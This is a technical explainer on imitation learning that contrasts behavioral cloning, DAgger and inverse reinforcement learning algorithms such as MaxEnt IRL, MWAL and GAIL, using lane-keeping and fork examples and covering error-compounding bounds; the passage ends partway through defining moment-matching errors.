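# Inverse reinforcement learning as on-policy imitation: what interaction during training buys and what it costs

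## Imitation learning and what the learner is allowed to observe

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from examples of an expert performing it. The usual alternative for tasks that unfold over many steps is reinforcement learning, in which the system tries out actions and a reward function scores the results. For many tasks, nobody can write down that function. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the example of highway driving, where a good driver trades off speed, following distance, choice of lane and distance from pedestrians. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but they did not believe they could put numbers on those trade-offs, which are much easier to demonstrate.

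Most methods learn from demonstrations in one of two ways. Behavioral cloning (BC) fits a function that predicts the expert's action from the expert's situation. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) learns a reward function from the demonstrations, then trains the system on that reward by reinforcement learning. An IRL learner, unlike a BC learner, therefore has to act during training and observe what its actions lead to.

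### The imitation problem

A car learning to stay in its lane, for example, has a computer that receives a description of the situation, the *state* s, ten times a second. The state includes the car's position between the lane markings, its heading, its speed and perhaps a camera image. The computer then picks an *action* a, here a steering angle. The *transition* probabilities give the chance of each next state for each state and action, and they depend on the physics of the car and on the traffic. An episode lasts T steps, and T is called the *horizon*. A two-minute drive at ten decisions a second has a horizon of 1,200.

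A *policy* π gives a probability for each action in each state. Running it for one episode, on a real road, in a simulator or in a learned model, produces a *rollout*, a trajectory of states and actions. The learner observes only trajectories produced by the expert's policy, π_E, not the policy itself.

A reward r(s, a) scores each step, say 1 inside the lane and 0 outside it. The sum over an episode is the *return*, and a policy's performance is its expected return:

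J(π) = E_π[ r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(s_T, a_T) ]

Imitation learning assumes that such a reward exists and that the learner cannot observe it. The *imitation gap*, J(π_E) − J(π), is the return the learner loses by driving with its own policy instead of the expert's. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) treats closing this gap as the goal of imitation.

The *state distribution* d_π is how often a policy π visits each state, averaged over the T steps. Ordinary supervised learning can ignore this because a program that labels photographs doesn't affect which photograph comes next. But a driving policy's actions affect which states it visits, so a policy that steers slightly too far left will encounter the left shoulder more often than the expert did, and it will have few training examples for those states.

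Two further quantities measure expected return partway through an episode. The value V^π(s) is the expected return from state s onward if π chooses every remaining action. Q^π(s, a) is the expected return from s if the next action is a and π chooses every action after that. Suppose the car is near the right edge of its lane. V for the expert's policy is still high there, because the expert would steer back. Q for "steer further right" may be almost as high if the shoulder is wide, or far lower if there is a ditch.

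### Three kinds of access

The imitation gap is the difference between the expected return over the expert's trajectories and the expected return over the learner's. Demonstrations provide an estimate of the first term, but estimating the second requires running the learner.

There are other ways to write the same number. Swamy and colleagues use a standard identity, the performance difference lemma, to turn it into a sum over the expert's trajectories alone:

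J(π_E) − J(π) = E_expert[ Σₜ Q^π(sₜ, aₜ) − V^π(sₜ) ]

Each term measures how much the expert's action would gain over the learner's own choice in a state the expert visited, with the learner driving from then on. If the learner's choices agree with the expert's in all those states, every term averages to zero, and nobody has to drive anywhere to check the agreement. The lemma also works in the other direction:

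J(π_E) − J(π) = E_learner[ Σₜ V^{π_E}(sₜ) − Q^{π_E}(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here the states are the ones the learner reaches, and each term measures how much is lost by taking the learner's action instead of the expert's, assuming the expert acts from then on. Estimating this loss requires rollouts and an expert who will say what they would do in the learner's states. No method can evaluate any of these expressions directly because the true reward is unknown, so Swamy and colleagues consider the worst case over a class of candidate functions. Even so, the information each form requires corresponds to a family of methods.

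Behavioral cloning (BC) needs only a recording of the expert, and picks the policy with the smallest average prediction error over the expert's state distribution. *A Survey of Imitation Learning* (Zare, Kebria and colleagues, 2023) lists two advantages of BC, which are that it requires no knowledge of the environment's dynamics and takes little compute. However, the recording lacks examples of recovering from mistakes. A competent driver rarely drifts onto the shoulder, so the learner doesn't see how to steer back.

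A *queryable expert* can fill that gap. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced the best-known method of this kind, DAgger (dataset aggregation). As in cloning, the expert drives first, and a supervised learning algorithm fits a policy to the recording. Then the learner drives, and for every state along its route the expert supplies the steering angle they would have chosen. That angle is added to the data but does not control the car. The algorithm refits the policy to all the data collected so far, and the learner drives again.

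Ross and colleagues compared behavioral cloning with DAgger on a kart-racing game, using a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point. Both methods fitted a linear steering rule to a human player's steering, and DAgger added about 1,000 examples per round. Cloning did not improve with more data, because the human's laps were nearly all alike. The DAgger policy almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. Bagnell (2015) reports in *An Invitation to Imitation* that the cloned policy failed three to four times a lap. He rules out underfitting and overfitting, because a linear rule was adequate for the task and the error on held-out expert data was close to the training error. The test is small and uses a single track, but it isolates the problem well, since the cloned rule drove badly in the states it reached itself despite predicting the human's steering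 accurately in the states the human visited.

DAgger requires a lot of work from the expert. In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could label thousands of states, but a human expert in a driving task has to keep giving steering angles for a car that isn't following them. Zare and colleagues report that frequent queries are mentally demanding and that the resulting labels can be late or wrong. Later variants let the human decide when to step in, or let the robot ask for help within a fixed budget of interventions. These variants reduce the work, but someone still has to be available during training.

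IRL does not need that person, only the demonstrations and an environment to act in. When the simulated car drifts onto the shoulder, the learner sees what follows, including any crash. It can also compare its trajectory with the expert's and register that the expert spent no time there. It does not learn how the expert would have steered back, so it has to find a way back by trial and error, with the learned reward as its only guide. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) illustrates the difference with the board game Go. It describes a cloned policy stuck in a losing position unlike any in its training set, from which an IRL learner could work out by practice how to win.

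| Method | Expert demonstrations | Where its own actions lead | What the expert would do there |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC | yes | no | no |
| IRL | yes | yes | no |
| DAgger | yes | yes | yes |

Interacting with an environment also takes time and can be unsafe, as Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2019) point out in *Recent Advances in Imitation Learning from Observation*. The danger is serious for a car on a public road. A simulator removes it, if one exists that behaves enough like the road. IRL also generally requires more computation than cloning, as *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes.

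The demonstrations may contain less information than the table suggests. A dashboard video shows where the car went but not the steering angles, so plain BC has no actions to learn to predict. A learner that can interact with the environment can still compare the states it visits with those in the video, but this is not always enough. In an example from Torabi and colleagues, two agents circling a ring in opposite directions at the same speed visit the same states equally often. Comparing pairs of successive states tells them apart.

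### Two meanings of "on-policy"

BC is *off-policy* imitation and IRL is *on-policy* imitation, in the terms used by *Identifying Differential Patient Care Through Inverse Intent Inference* (2024). These labels can be confusing because both terms already had another meaning in reinforcement learning.

In reinforcement learning, "on-policy" and "off-policy" describe the data behind an update. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the policy that an algorithm is learning from the "behavior policy" that collects its experience, and the two need not match. Deep Q-learning, for instance, stores every transition (state, action, reward, next state) in a replay buffer and updates its estimate of Q on random samples from that buffer. It is off-policy because many of those samples come from earlier versions of the policy. An on-policy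 algorithm would collect fresh episodes with the current policy for each update.

Imitation learning is on-policy if its objective, the quantity that training tries to reduce, depends on rollouts of the learner's own policy. Matching the expert's reward is on-policy, as Swamy and colleagues stress, because comparing the learner's reward with the expert's requires trajectories from the learner.

An IRL method can therefore run deep Q-learning with a replay buffer and still be on-policy imitation. The algorithm may update the car's policy on a transition from a thousand laps ago, because that transition is still a correct record of how the car responds to a steering angle, and the algorithm can rescore it whenever the learned reward changes. But the goal of training is to shrink the difference between the expert's driving and the current policy's driving, and expert recordings don't show how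 the current policy drives. DAgger is similar in that it refits on old data at every round but aims to reduce the learner's error in the states the learner itself visits. BC uses no rollouts during training.

### From recovering a reward to matching performance

Lane keeping was one of the field's earliest problems. In 1989 Dean Pomerleau trained a small neural network to steer Carnegie Mellon's NavLab vehicle. As Bagnell tells it, Pomerleau drove the vehicle while a computer recorded coarse camera images and steering angles, and the network learned to predict the angle from the image. This was behavioral cloning. Pomerleau already knew its weakness, and the remedies included synthetic training data and extra weight on difficult examples.

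Inferring the purpose behind behavior has a separate, older history in control theory, which Bagnell traces to work by Rudolf Kalman in 1964. Bagnell prefers that tradition's name, inverse optimal control, because reinforcement learning treats the environment as unknown, while many of the inverse methods assume a model of it. The reinforcement learning version goes back to Stuart Russell's three-page abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked the problem out for the case where the observed behavior is optimal. They wanted to extract the reward, either to help a machine acquire a skill or to find out what a natural system is optimizing.

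Many different rewards can make the same policy optimal. Doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best, and a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that even perfect information about optimal behavior does not identify the reward. On a road with a barrier along the edge of the lane, a reward for staying between the markings and a reward for keeping away from the barrier can lead to the same steering, but they lead to different steering if the barrier is removed. Anyone who wants to reuse the reward on another road, or to learn what the driver cared about, has to determine which reward explains the driving. Demonstrations from sufficiently different environments can help, and Cao and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a class of problems that favors some randomness in the policy. Skalse and Abate (2024)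 point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that inferring a reward from behavior also requires a model of how the two are related, and that this relationship is very complex for humans.

Abbeel and Ng got around the ambiguity by changing the goal. They assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, such as "in the right lane" or "has just hit another car", with unknown weights w. Let Φ(π) be the list of expected feature totals when π drives, with later steps counting for somewhat less. A policy's value is then w · Φ(π). If the learner's totals lie within a distance ε of the expert's, and the weights have length at most 1, then

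|w · Φ(π) − w · Φ(π_E)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖Φ(π) − Φ(π_E)‖ ≤ ε

This holds for every such w, including the true one, so the learner never has to identify it. If the true reward is only approximately a weighted sum of the features, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest approximation error.

Their driving experiment shows that a learner can match behavior using a doubtful reward. One author drove a simulated highway for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm tried to reproduce each style. The "nice" driver, who avoided collisions and preferred the right lane, spent 59.8% of the time in that lane, and the learned policy spent 60.4%. The match was looser for the "nasty" driver, who aimed at other cars. That driver spent 47% of the time in the middle lane and the learner 32%, though the two collided about equally often. In the fifth style, the driver kept to the middle lane and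 ignored all other traffic. The learned policy also stayed in the middle lane the whole time, but its reward put a small positive weight on collisions, to which the driver was supposed to be indifferent. That weight is wrong as a description of the driver's intentions, but it did no visible harm to the imitation.

Imitation still requires more than a reward that fits the expert. The all-zero reward fits perfectly, but the car would learn nothing from it. Ng and Russell therefore preferred rewards that separate the observed policy as sharply as possible from other policies. Abbeel and Ng kept this idea but used the learner's own earlier attempts as the other policies, so that each new reward favors the expert over everything the learner has tried so far.

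## The training loop of inverse reinforcement learning

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm alternates between updating the reward and training a new policy on it. Later IRL algorithms do the same, but differ mainly in how far they train the policy before updating the reward again and in which of the resulting policies they keep.

### One cycle

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Roll out the policy | current policy, environment | learner's trajectories |
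| Compare | learner's trajectories, demonstrations | difference in visits to each state and action |
| Update the reward | current reward, difference in visits | new reward |
| Improve the policy | new reward, current policy, environment | new policy |

Suppose the lane-keeping car drives 50 two-minute episodes in a simulator with its current policy. On average, it spends 90 of each episode's 1,200 steps on the shoulder and 700 near the middle of the lane. The expert's demonstrations average none on the shoulder and 1,000 near the middle. The algorithm therefore lowers the reward for the shoulder and raises it for the middle of the lane. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy on the new reward, usually by driving many more episodes, and the next cycle starts from the improved policy. This policy training is the *inner loop*, and the reward updates around it are the *outer loop*.

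The rule for updating the reward comes from a short calculation. Write J(π, f) for the expected return of π under a candidate reward f, and N_π(s, a) for the expected number of times per episode that π takes action a in state s. N_E is the same count for the expert. Then

J(π_E, f) − J(π, f) = Σ f(s, a) · [ N_E(s, a) − N_π(s, a) ]

where the sum runs over all states and actions. Raising f by one unit at a particular state and action changes the gap by the amount in brackets. To widen the gap, the algorithm has to raise f where the expert goes more often and lower it where the learner does.

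The reward f is usually a weighted sum of features or a neural network, because a car's camera almost never records the same image twice and a separate reward for every state would be useless. The algorithm adjusts the parameters of f in the direction that widens the gap. Lowering the reward for one stretch of shoulder then also lowers it for other stretches that look similar.

### The cycle as a game

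Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, write the whole procedure as a game between two players, both of them parts of the training program:

min over π in Π, max over f in F: J(π_E, f) − J(π, f)

One player picks a policy from a class Π to make the gap small, and the other picks a reward f from a class F to make it large. The rewards in F are bounded, here between −1 and 1, because otherwise multiplying f by ten would multiply the gap by ten without changing how the learner or the expert drives. If F contains the true reward, the maximum gap over F is at least as large as the true imitation gap, so keeping the maximum small keeps the true gap small.

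Swamy and colleagues also assume that F contains −f whenever it contains f. A learner that outscores the expert on f then falls short on −f, so the value of the game can't drop below zero, and the expert's policy attains zero. The learner therefore does best by matching the expert's scores rather than exceeding them.

If each player responds fully to the other's latest move, the two can cycle without settling. The usual remedy is to let one player respond fully while the other moves slowly, using a *no-regret* method. A method has no regret if its average result over many rounds approaches that of the best single choice in hindsight. Gradient steps of a suitable size have this property. In *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021), the error remaining after K rounds is proportional to 1/√K for typical methods of this kind, so halving the error takes four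 times as many rounds.

A *dual* algorithm changes the reward slowly and solves for the best policy at each step, while a *primal* algorithm changes the policy slowly and solves for the best reward. The names come from constrained optimization. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) start from the problem of finding the most random policy that visits every state-action pair exactly as often as the expert does. They prove that IRL with no restriction on the reward is the dual of this problem, with the rewards as the Lagrange multipliers of the matching constraints. The reward for a state rises as long as the learner visits it less often than the expert does.

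### Dual algorithms and the entropy term

In pseudocode, a dual algorithm looks like this:

```
f ← 0
for i = 1 … N:
    π_i ← policy with the highest J(π, f) + H(π)       (full RL run)
    f   ← f + η · (expert's visits − visits of π_i)    (one small step)
return a mixture of π_1 … π_N, or one of them
```

Here η is the step size and H(π) is the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads probability across actions. *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) also updates the reward with one gradient step per round. Swamy and colleagues (2023) instead refit the reward every round against an even mixture of all the policies so far, with a penalty term for stability. The reward still changes slowly, because each new policy joins a larger mixture and so changes it less.

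The entropy term goes back to Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Many different policies can match the expert's feature totals, and nothing in Abbeel and Ng's method says which to prefer. Ziebart and colleagues choose the distribution over whole paths that matches the totals and is otherwise as even as possible. When actions have predictable results, this distribution has a simple form:

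P(path) = exp(total reward of the path) / Z

Z is the sum of the exponentials of total reward over all possible paths, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two paths with the same total reward are equally likely, and a path whose total is higher by 1 is about 2.7 times as likely. When actions have random results, Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that assumes the randomness has only a limited effect on behavior.

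They choose the reward weights that make the demonstrated paths most probable under this formula. The gradient is the expert's feature totals minus the learner's, which gives the same update rule as the game, but derived from maximum likelihood.

Their algorithm computes the learner's totals exactly, without sampling rollouts, because it assumes a known model of the environment. It does this in two passes. The backward pass starts from the last step and adds up the exponentiated rewards of everything that can follow each action, which gives the action probabilities. The forward pass starts from the initial state and uses those probabilities to compute how often the policy visits each state. This is still on-policy imitation, since the comparison uses the learner's own state distribution, but it requires a model small enough to go through state by state.

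### A two-outcome example

A car at a fork can turn left and reach L or turn right and reach R. The expert always reaches L. The learned reward has one weight for each destination, w_L and w_R, both starting at zero. With the entropy term, the best policy is a softmax at temperature 1:

share of L = exp(w_L) / (exp(w_L) + exp(w_R))

A lower temperature would make the policy favor the better destination more sharply. At the start the learner goes to each destination half the time. The expert's visits minus the learner's are 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 for L and 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 for R. With a step size of 1, these are also the new weights, and the learner's share of L rises to 0.73. Repeating the cycle gives:

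| Round | w_L | w_R | Learner's share of L | Expert's share minus learner's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.77 | −0.77 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.95 | −0.95 | 0.87 | 0.13 |

The updates shrink as the learner gets closer to the expert. After 100 rounds the share is about 0.995, but it never reaches 1, because a softmax gives every option some probability unless the weights are infinite. The final weights therefore depend on when training stops, and they are a poor measure of how strongly the expert prefers L.

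Without the entropy term, the policy would always go to whichever destination had the higher weight. The learner would then match this expert exactly after one update, but it would have trouble with a less consistent expert. Suppose the expert reaches L on 70% of trips. If the learner splits ties evenly, its share of L over successive rounds is 0.5, 1, 0, 1, 1, after which the weights return to zero and the sequence repeats. None of these policies is close to the expert, although their average is exactly 0.7. With the entropy term, the share goes 0.50, 0.60, 0.65, 0.67 and settles at 0.70.

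Swamy and colleagues give this instability as the reason for the entropy term in *Of Moments and Matching*. Without the term, a dual algorithm usually jumps from policy to policy as the reward changes, but adding it lets the algorithm end with a single usable policy. One drawback is that a randomizing policy can't perfectly copy a deterministic expert.

### What a rollout adds

BC would have solved the original fork by counting the expert's turns, which were all to the left. To show what rollouts contribute, the example needs a state that the demonstrations leave out. Suppose the road to R now passes through a junction X, where the car can turn off to L or continue to R. The expert still drives directly to L and never reaches X.

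With all weights at zero, the maximum entropy policy takes each of the three routes a third of the time. (A policy that randomized separately at each turn would take the direct route half the time and the others a quarter each. Ziebart and colleagues use a similar map to show how the two models differ.) On average, the learner's rollouts reach L on 2/3 of trips, X on 2/3 and R on 1/3. The expert always reaches L and never reaches X or R. After one update with step size 1, the weights are +0.33 for L, −0.67 for X and −0.33 for R.

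| Route | Total reward after the update | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| directly to L | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| through X to L | −0.33 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| through X to R | −1.00 | 0.33 | 0.15 |

The negative weight on X makes the learner less likely to enter the junction but doesn't affect what it does there, because the weight counts equally against both routes through X. That choice depends on the weights of L and R, and the probability of turning off to L has risen from 0.50 to 0.66. No demonstration contains a turn at X, but the demonstrations showed that L is a good place to be, and the rollouts showed that a car at X can still get there.

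BC's loss for this problem is −log π(left | fork), averaged over the demonstrations, so it does not depend on what the policy does at X. Two policies that agree at the fork have the same loss even if one always recovers from X and the other never does, and more demonstrations of the same trip would not separate them. A cloned policy's behavior at X depends on its starting parameters and on how it generalizes from the fork to X.

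The weight on X stays at zero unless some of the IRL learner's rollouts enter X, because the demonstrations never do. The same dependence appears in the reward used by AdRIL, a dual algorithm from *Of Moments and Matching*. In the simplest case, where the car never visits the same state twice, the reward is 1 at every state and action in the demonstrations, negative at those in the learner's earlier rollouts, and 0 everywhere else.

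The penalty can also be a mistake, since a state may be missing from the demonstrations only because there are few of them, not because the expert would avoid it. Ho and Ermon point out that in a large environment, a finite sample misses most of the states the expert would visit, so a learner that matched the sample exactly would have to avoid many good states. Restricting the reward to a few features or fitting a smooth function reduces the problem, because good states that resemble demonstrated ones then get similar rewards.

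### Multiplicative weights

Adding the difference in visits is only one way to move the reward slowly. MWAL (multiplicative weights for apprenticeship learning), which Syed and Schapire introduced in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, multiplies instead. Like Abbeel and Ng, they assume that the reward is a weighted sum of k known features, but their weights are never negative and always add up to 1. Each round has four steps:

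1. Scale the weights so that they add up to 1.
2. Find a nearly optimal policy for the resulting reward.
3. Estimate the feature totals of that policy.
4. Multiply each weight by a factor that is smaller the more the learner's total exceeds the expert's.

Features on which the learner lags behind the expert gain weight relative to the others, so the next policy has to do better on them. The number of rounds needed grows with ln k, compared with k ln k in the bound for Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.

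Papers disagree about whether MWAL is a primal or a dual algorithm. Swamy and colleagues (2023) list it as primal and attach Syed and Schapire's name to their primal pseudocode. But in Syed and Schapire's published algorithm, the reward changes slowly and the policy is nearly optimal in every round, which makes it dual under the definition above. Zahavy and colleagues also describe it as a slowly changing cost paired with a best-response policy.

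Requiring non-negative weights assumes that the designer knows in advance which features are good, such as staying in the lane or keeping clear of other cars. F then no longer contains the negative of every reward, so the learner can beat the expert. If some policy has higher totals than the expert on every feature, it is better under every allowed reward, and MWAL will tend toward such a policy instead of copying the expert's lapses. Syed and Schapire also run the method without an expert by setting the expert's totals to zero, which produces the policy with the best worst case over all allowed weights. These advantages depend on getting the signs right. If the designer marks a harmful feature as good, the learner may accumulate more of it than the expert does.

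### Primal algorithms and GAIL

A primal algorithm reverses the speeds:

```
π ← initial policy
for i = 1 … N:
    roll out π
    f ← reward in F with the largest J(π_E, f) − J(π, f)   (solved fully)
    π ← π after a small RL step on f
return a mixture of the policies, or one of them
```

*Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* (Ho, Gupta and Ermon, 2016) gives an algorithm of this form. When the reward is linear in the features, solving for f takes almost no computation. If the weight vector can have length at most 1, the best one points in the direction of the difference between the expert's feature totals and the learner's. If the weights must be non-negative and sum to 1, all the weight goes on the feature where the learner is furthest behind the expert.

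The policy step is harder. A basic policy gradient uses the learner's rollouts to make an action more likely if high learned reward followed it. Its estimates are very noisy, and too large an update can ruin the policy. Ho and colleagues therefore use trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how much each update can change the action probabilities, averaged over the states in the rollouts.

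A policy can also change slowly even if it is fully trained in every round. In the 2023 pseudocode by Swamy and colleagues, the primal algorithm solves a complete reinforcement learning problem each round, but it uses the average of all the rewards so far. By round 100, a new reward makes up only a hundredth of that average, so the policy changes little between rounds.

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), from Ho and Ermon, replaces the linear reward with a classifier. Its *discriminator* D(s, a) is a neural network that estimates the probability that a state and action came from the learner and not from the expert. The objective is

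min over π, max over D: E_π[ log D(s, a) ] + E_expert[ log(1 − D(s, a)) ] − λH(π)

where λ sets the strength of the entropy term. In each cycle, the algorithm samples trajectories from the current policy, takes one gradient step to make the discriminator more accurate, and takes one TRPO step on the policy with −log D as the reward.

When the learner and the expert supply equal amounts of data, the most accurate discriminator outputs the learner's visits divided by the combined visits of both. In the lane-keeping example, only the learner goes onto the shoulder, so D there is 1 and the reward is 0. Near the middle of the lane, D is 700/1,700, or 0.41, and the reward is 0.89, so the policy step pushes the car toward the middle. If the learner matches the expert exactly, D is 0.5 and the reward is 0.69 everywhere. The final discriminator is then useless for training a new policy, because every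 action gets the same reward.

With a perfect discriminator at every step, GAIL would minimize the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the learner's and the expert's state-action distributions, a standard measure of how much they differ. In practice, the algorithm takes only one step on each network per cycle, so its reward is not a full best response. GAIL is therefore only approximately primal, and the approximation is reasonable only while the discriminator keeps up with the policy. The entropy term matters less here than in a dual algorithm, because small policy steps already prevent the jumping. Ho and Ermon set its weight λ to zero on all but one of their test tasks.

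### The likeness to generative adversarial networks

GAIL takes its name and its training scheme from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce data such as images. A generator turns random noise into an image, and a discriminator learns to tell generated images from real ones. The generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. In GAIL, the policy serves as the generator, and its trajectories replace the generated images.

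The main difference is the environment. In image generation, the gradient of the discriminator's output passes back through the image to the generator's parameters. A policy outputs only actions, and the road and the traffic determine which states follow. A model-free method like GAIL has no derivatives of those transitions, so it has to learn by trial and error which actions lead to states that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. This is why imitation needs reinforcement learning and not just the ordinary gradient descent used for image generation.

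Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, prove that the likeness can be exact. They work with whole trajectories τ and with a cost c, the negative of a reward. Their discriminator, which estimates the probability that a trajectory came from the expert, has a special form:

D(τ) = p(τ) / (p(τ) + q(τ)), with p(τ) = exp(−c(τ)) / Z

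Here q(τ) is the probability of the trajectory under the learner's own policy, which the algorithm can calculate, and p(τ) is the maximum entropy model of the expert. Only c and Z have to be learned. Finn and colleagues define the generator's loss as the average of log(1 − D) − log D over the learner's trajectories. Since (1 − D)/D equals q/p,

log(1 − D(τ)) − log D(τ) = log q(τ) + c(τ) + log Z

The average of the right-hand side is the expected cost minus the policy's entropy, plus a constant. This is the policy objective of maximum entropy IRL. When Z takes its best value, the discriminator's gradient also equals the maximum entropy gradient for the cost. In practice, the method estimates Z from the learner's rollouts mixed with demonstrations, so it doesn't need Ziebart and colleagues' exact calculation and can be used when the dynamics are unknown.

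The special form also keeps the final reward informative. Because q accounts for the learner's current behavior, the best c depends only on the expert's trajectories. When the learner matches the expert, D is still 0.5 everywhere, but c distinguishes good trajectories from bad ones.

### Which policy to keep

A run of N cycles produces N policies, and the last is not necessarily the best. In the fork example with the inconsistent expert and no entropy term, the last policy might go to R every time. The theory mostly supports the average. Ren and colleagues give a proof that fits in a few lines. Suppose that each policy π_i is optimal for the reward f_i of its round, and let r be the true reward. Then

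average of [ J(π_E, r) − J(π_i, r) ] ≤ average of [ J(π_E, f_i) − J(π_i, f_i) ] + average regret ≤ average regret

The first inequality holds because the no-regret rewards f_i separated the expert from the learner almost as well as any fixed reward could have, including r. The second holds because π_i is optimal for f_i, so the expert can't score higher under f_i. The average regret goes to zero as the number of rounds grows. These inequalities don't bound the gap for any particular π_i.

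To use the average, the learner picks one of the policies at random at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. If it picked again at every step, it could drive into a parked car that one policy passes on the left and another passes on the right. Syed and Schapire give every policy the same probability, while Abbeel and Ng calculate the mixture whose feature totals come closest to the expert's.

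Zahavy and colleagues describe how to turn the mixture into a single policy by averaging the policies' state-action visits and dividing by the total visits to each state. The resulting action probabilities reproduce the average visits. This is easy when the states fit in a table but impractical when they are camera images. Training a fresh policy on the final reward does not generally work instead. Zahavy and colleagues point out that any reward has an optimal policy that never randomizes, while some goals require randomizing, so even the best possible reward may not produce the right policy. For the driver who reaches L on 70% of trips, a reward that favors either destination gives the wrong policy, and a reward that favors neither is compatible with every policy.

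Storing and deploying hundreds of neural networks is awkward, so in practice it is simpler to pick one. Syed and Schapire note that at least one policy in the mixture has a gap no larger than the average, but finding it is difficult because the true reward is unknown. Abbeel and Ng suggest that the designer inspect the policies and choose one that performs acceptably. The 2023 algorithms by Swamy and colleagues return the policy with the lowest validation error. Computing that error requires a substitute for the true reward, such as how closely the policy's rollouts match held-out demonstrations, and a policy can score well on the substitute and still lose return on the task.

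## How mistakes grow over an episode with and without rollouts

Suppose a cloned policy picks the wrong action in one of every thousand states the expert visits. If its mistakes didn't affect later states, a 100-step episode would contain 0.1 mistakes on average. But a mistake can take the learner to states where it makes more mistakes, or where no action can undo the damage. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that because of these *compounding errors*, the guarantee for behavioral cloning gets worse with the square of the horizon. The corresponding guarantee for IRL gets worse only in proportion to the horizon, although part of that difference comes from measuring the training error differently.

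### The quadratic bound for behavioral cloning

Let ε be the learner's rate of wrong actions in the states the expert visits, averaged over the T steps. If the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, then

J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ εT²

Syed and Schapire, in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, prove a bound of this kind in a few lines by separating the trajectories on which the two policies always agree from the rest. Suppose the learner and the expert drive identical cars through identical traffic, and neither policy randomizes. The two cars stay in the same state until the first disagreement. That disagreement happens in a state the expert visits, so its probability at any step is at most the learner's error rate at that step, and the chance of a disagreement during the episode is at most εT. An episode with a disagreement loses at most T, and every other episode loses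 nothing, so the expected loss is at most εT².

In the bound εT², one factor of T is the number of steps at which a mistake can happen, and the other is the number of steps that a single mistake can spoil. Bagnell therefore suggests reading T as an *effective* horizon, such as the time over which one mistake can have consequences. A two-minute drive has 1,200 decisions, but if the effects of any mistake disappear within 20 steps, the bound with T = 1,200 is far too pessimistic.

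The loss does grow this fast in some problems. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program learns to predict each item of a sequence from the correct previous item, with an error rate of ε. At test time, it has to use its own previous prediction instead, so after one error its outputs stay wrong until a second error corrects them. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, Kääriäinen's formula gives 4.7 wrong outputs on average, compared with 0.1 if the errors were independent. The quadratic bound is still a worst case, and a newer analysis that measures BC's error by log loss finds a much milder dependence on the horizon.

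The rate of wrong actions is harder to interpret if the expert randomizes. Suppose an expert driver passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time, and the two sides are equally safe. A policy that always passes on the left has an error rate of 0.5 there but loses nothing. Syed and Schapire bound the loss by 2√ε · T² for an arbitrary expert and by 4εT³ for an optimal one. With T = 100, these bounds guarantee a loss of at most 10 if the error rate is no more than about one in 4 million for the arbitrary expert or one in 400,000 for the optimal one. For an expert who never randomizes, one in a thousand is enough.

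Counting wrong actions makes even less sense if the action is a steering angle, because a learner almost never reproduces the angle exactly, so the error has to be measured as a distance. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that the loss can grow exponentially with the horizon, even in systems that are stable both with and without feedback control. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) derives growth of 2^T under a standard bound on supervised error. At that rate, an error of a millimeter becomes about a meter in ten steps. The paper also proves that the learner can slow this growth by committing to several actions at once, or by choosing each action from an older observation. The 2025 paper lists the benefits and limits of interaction in such systems as an open question, so the comparison between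 εT² and εT applies most clearly to problems with a limited set of distinct actions.

### Three kinds of error to reduce

In *Of Moments and Matching*, Swamy and colleagues derive bounds for BC, IRL and DAgger within a single framework. A *moment* is the expected value of some function of states and actions, such as the number of steps spent on the shoulder. As in the IRL game, the learner's error is the largest difference from the expert under any candidate function. Each family of methods has its own version of this error:

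U₁ = max over f: (1/T) · ( E_expert[ Σₜ f(sₜ, aₜ) ] − E_learner[ Σₜ f(sₜ, aₜ) ] )

U₂ = max over g: (1/T) · E_expert[ Σₜ g(sₜ, aₜ) − g(sₜ, π) ]

U₃ = max over h: (1/T) · E_learner[ Σₜ h(sₜ, π_E) − h(sₜ, aₜ) ]

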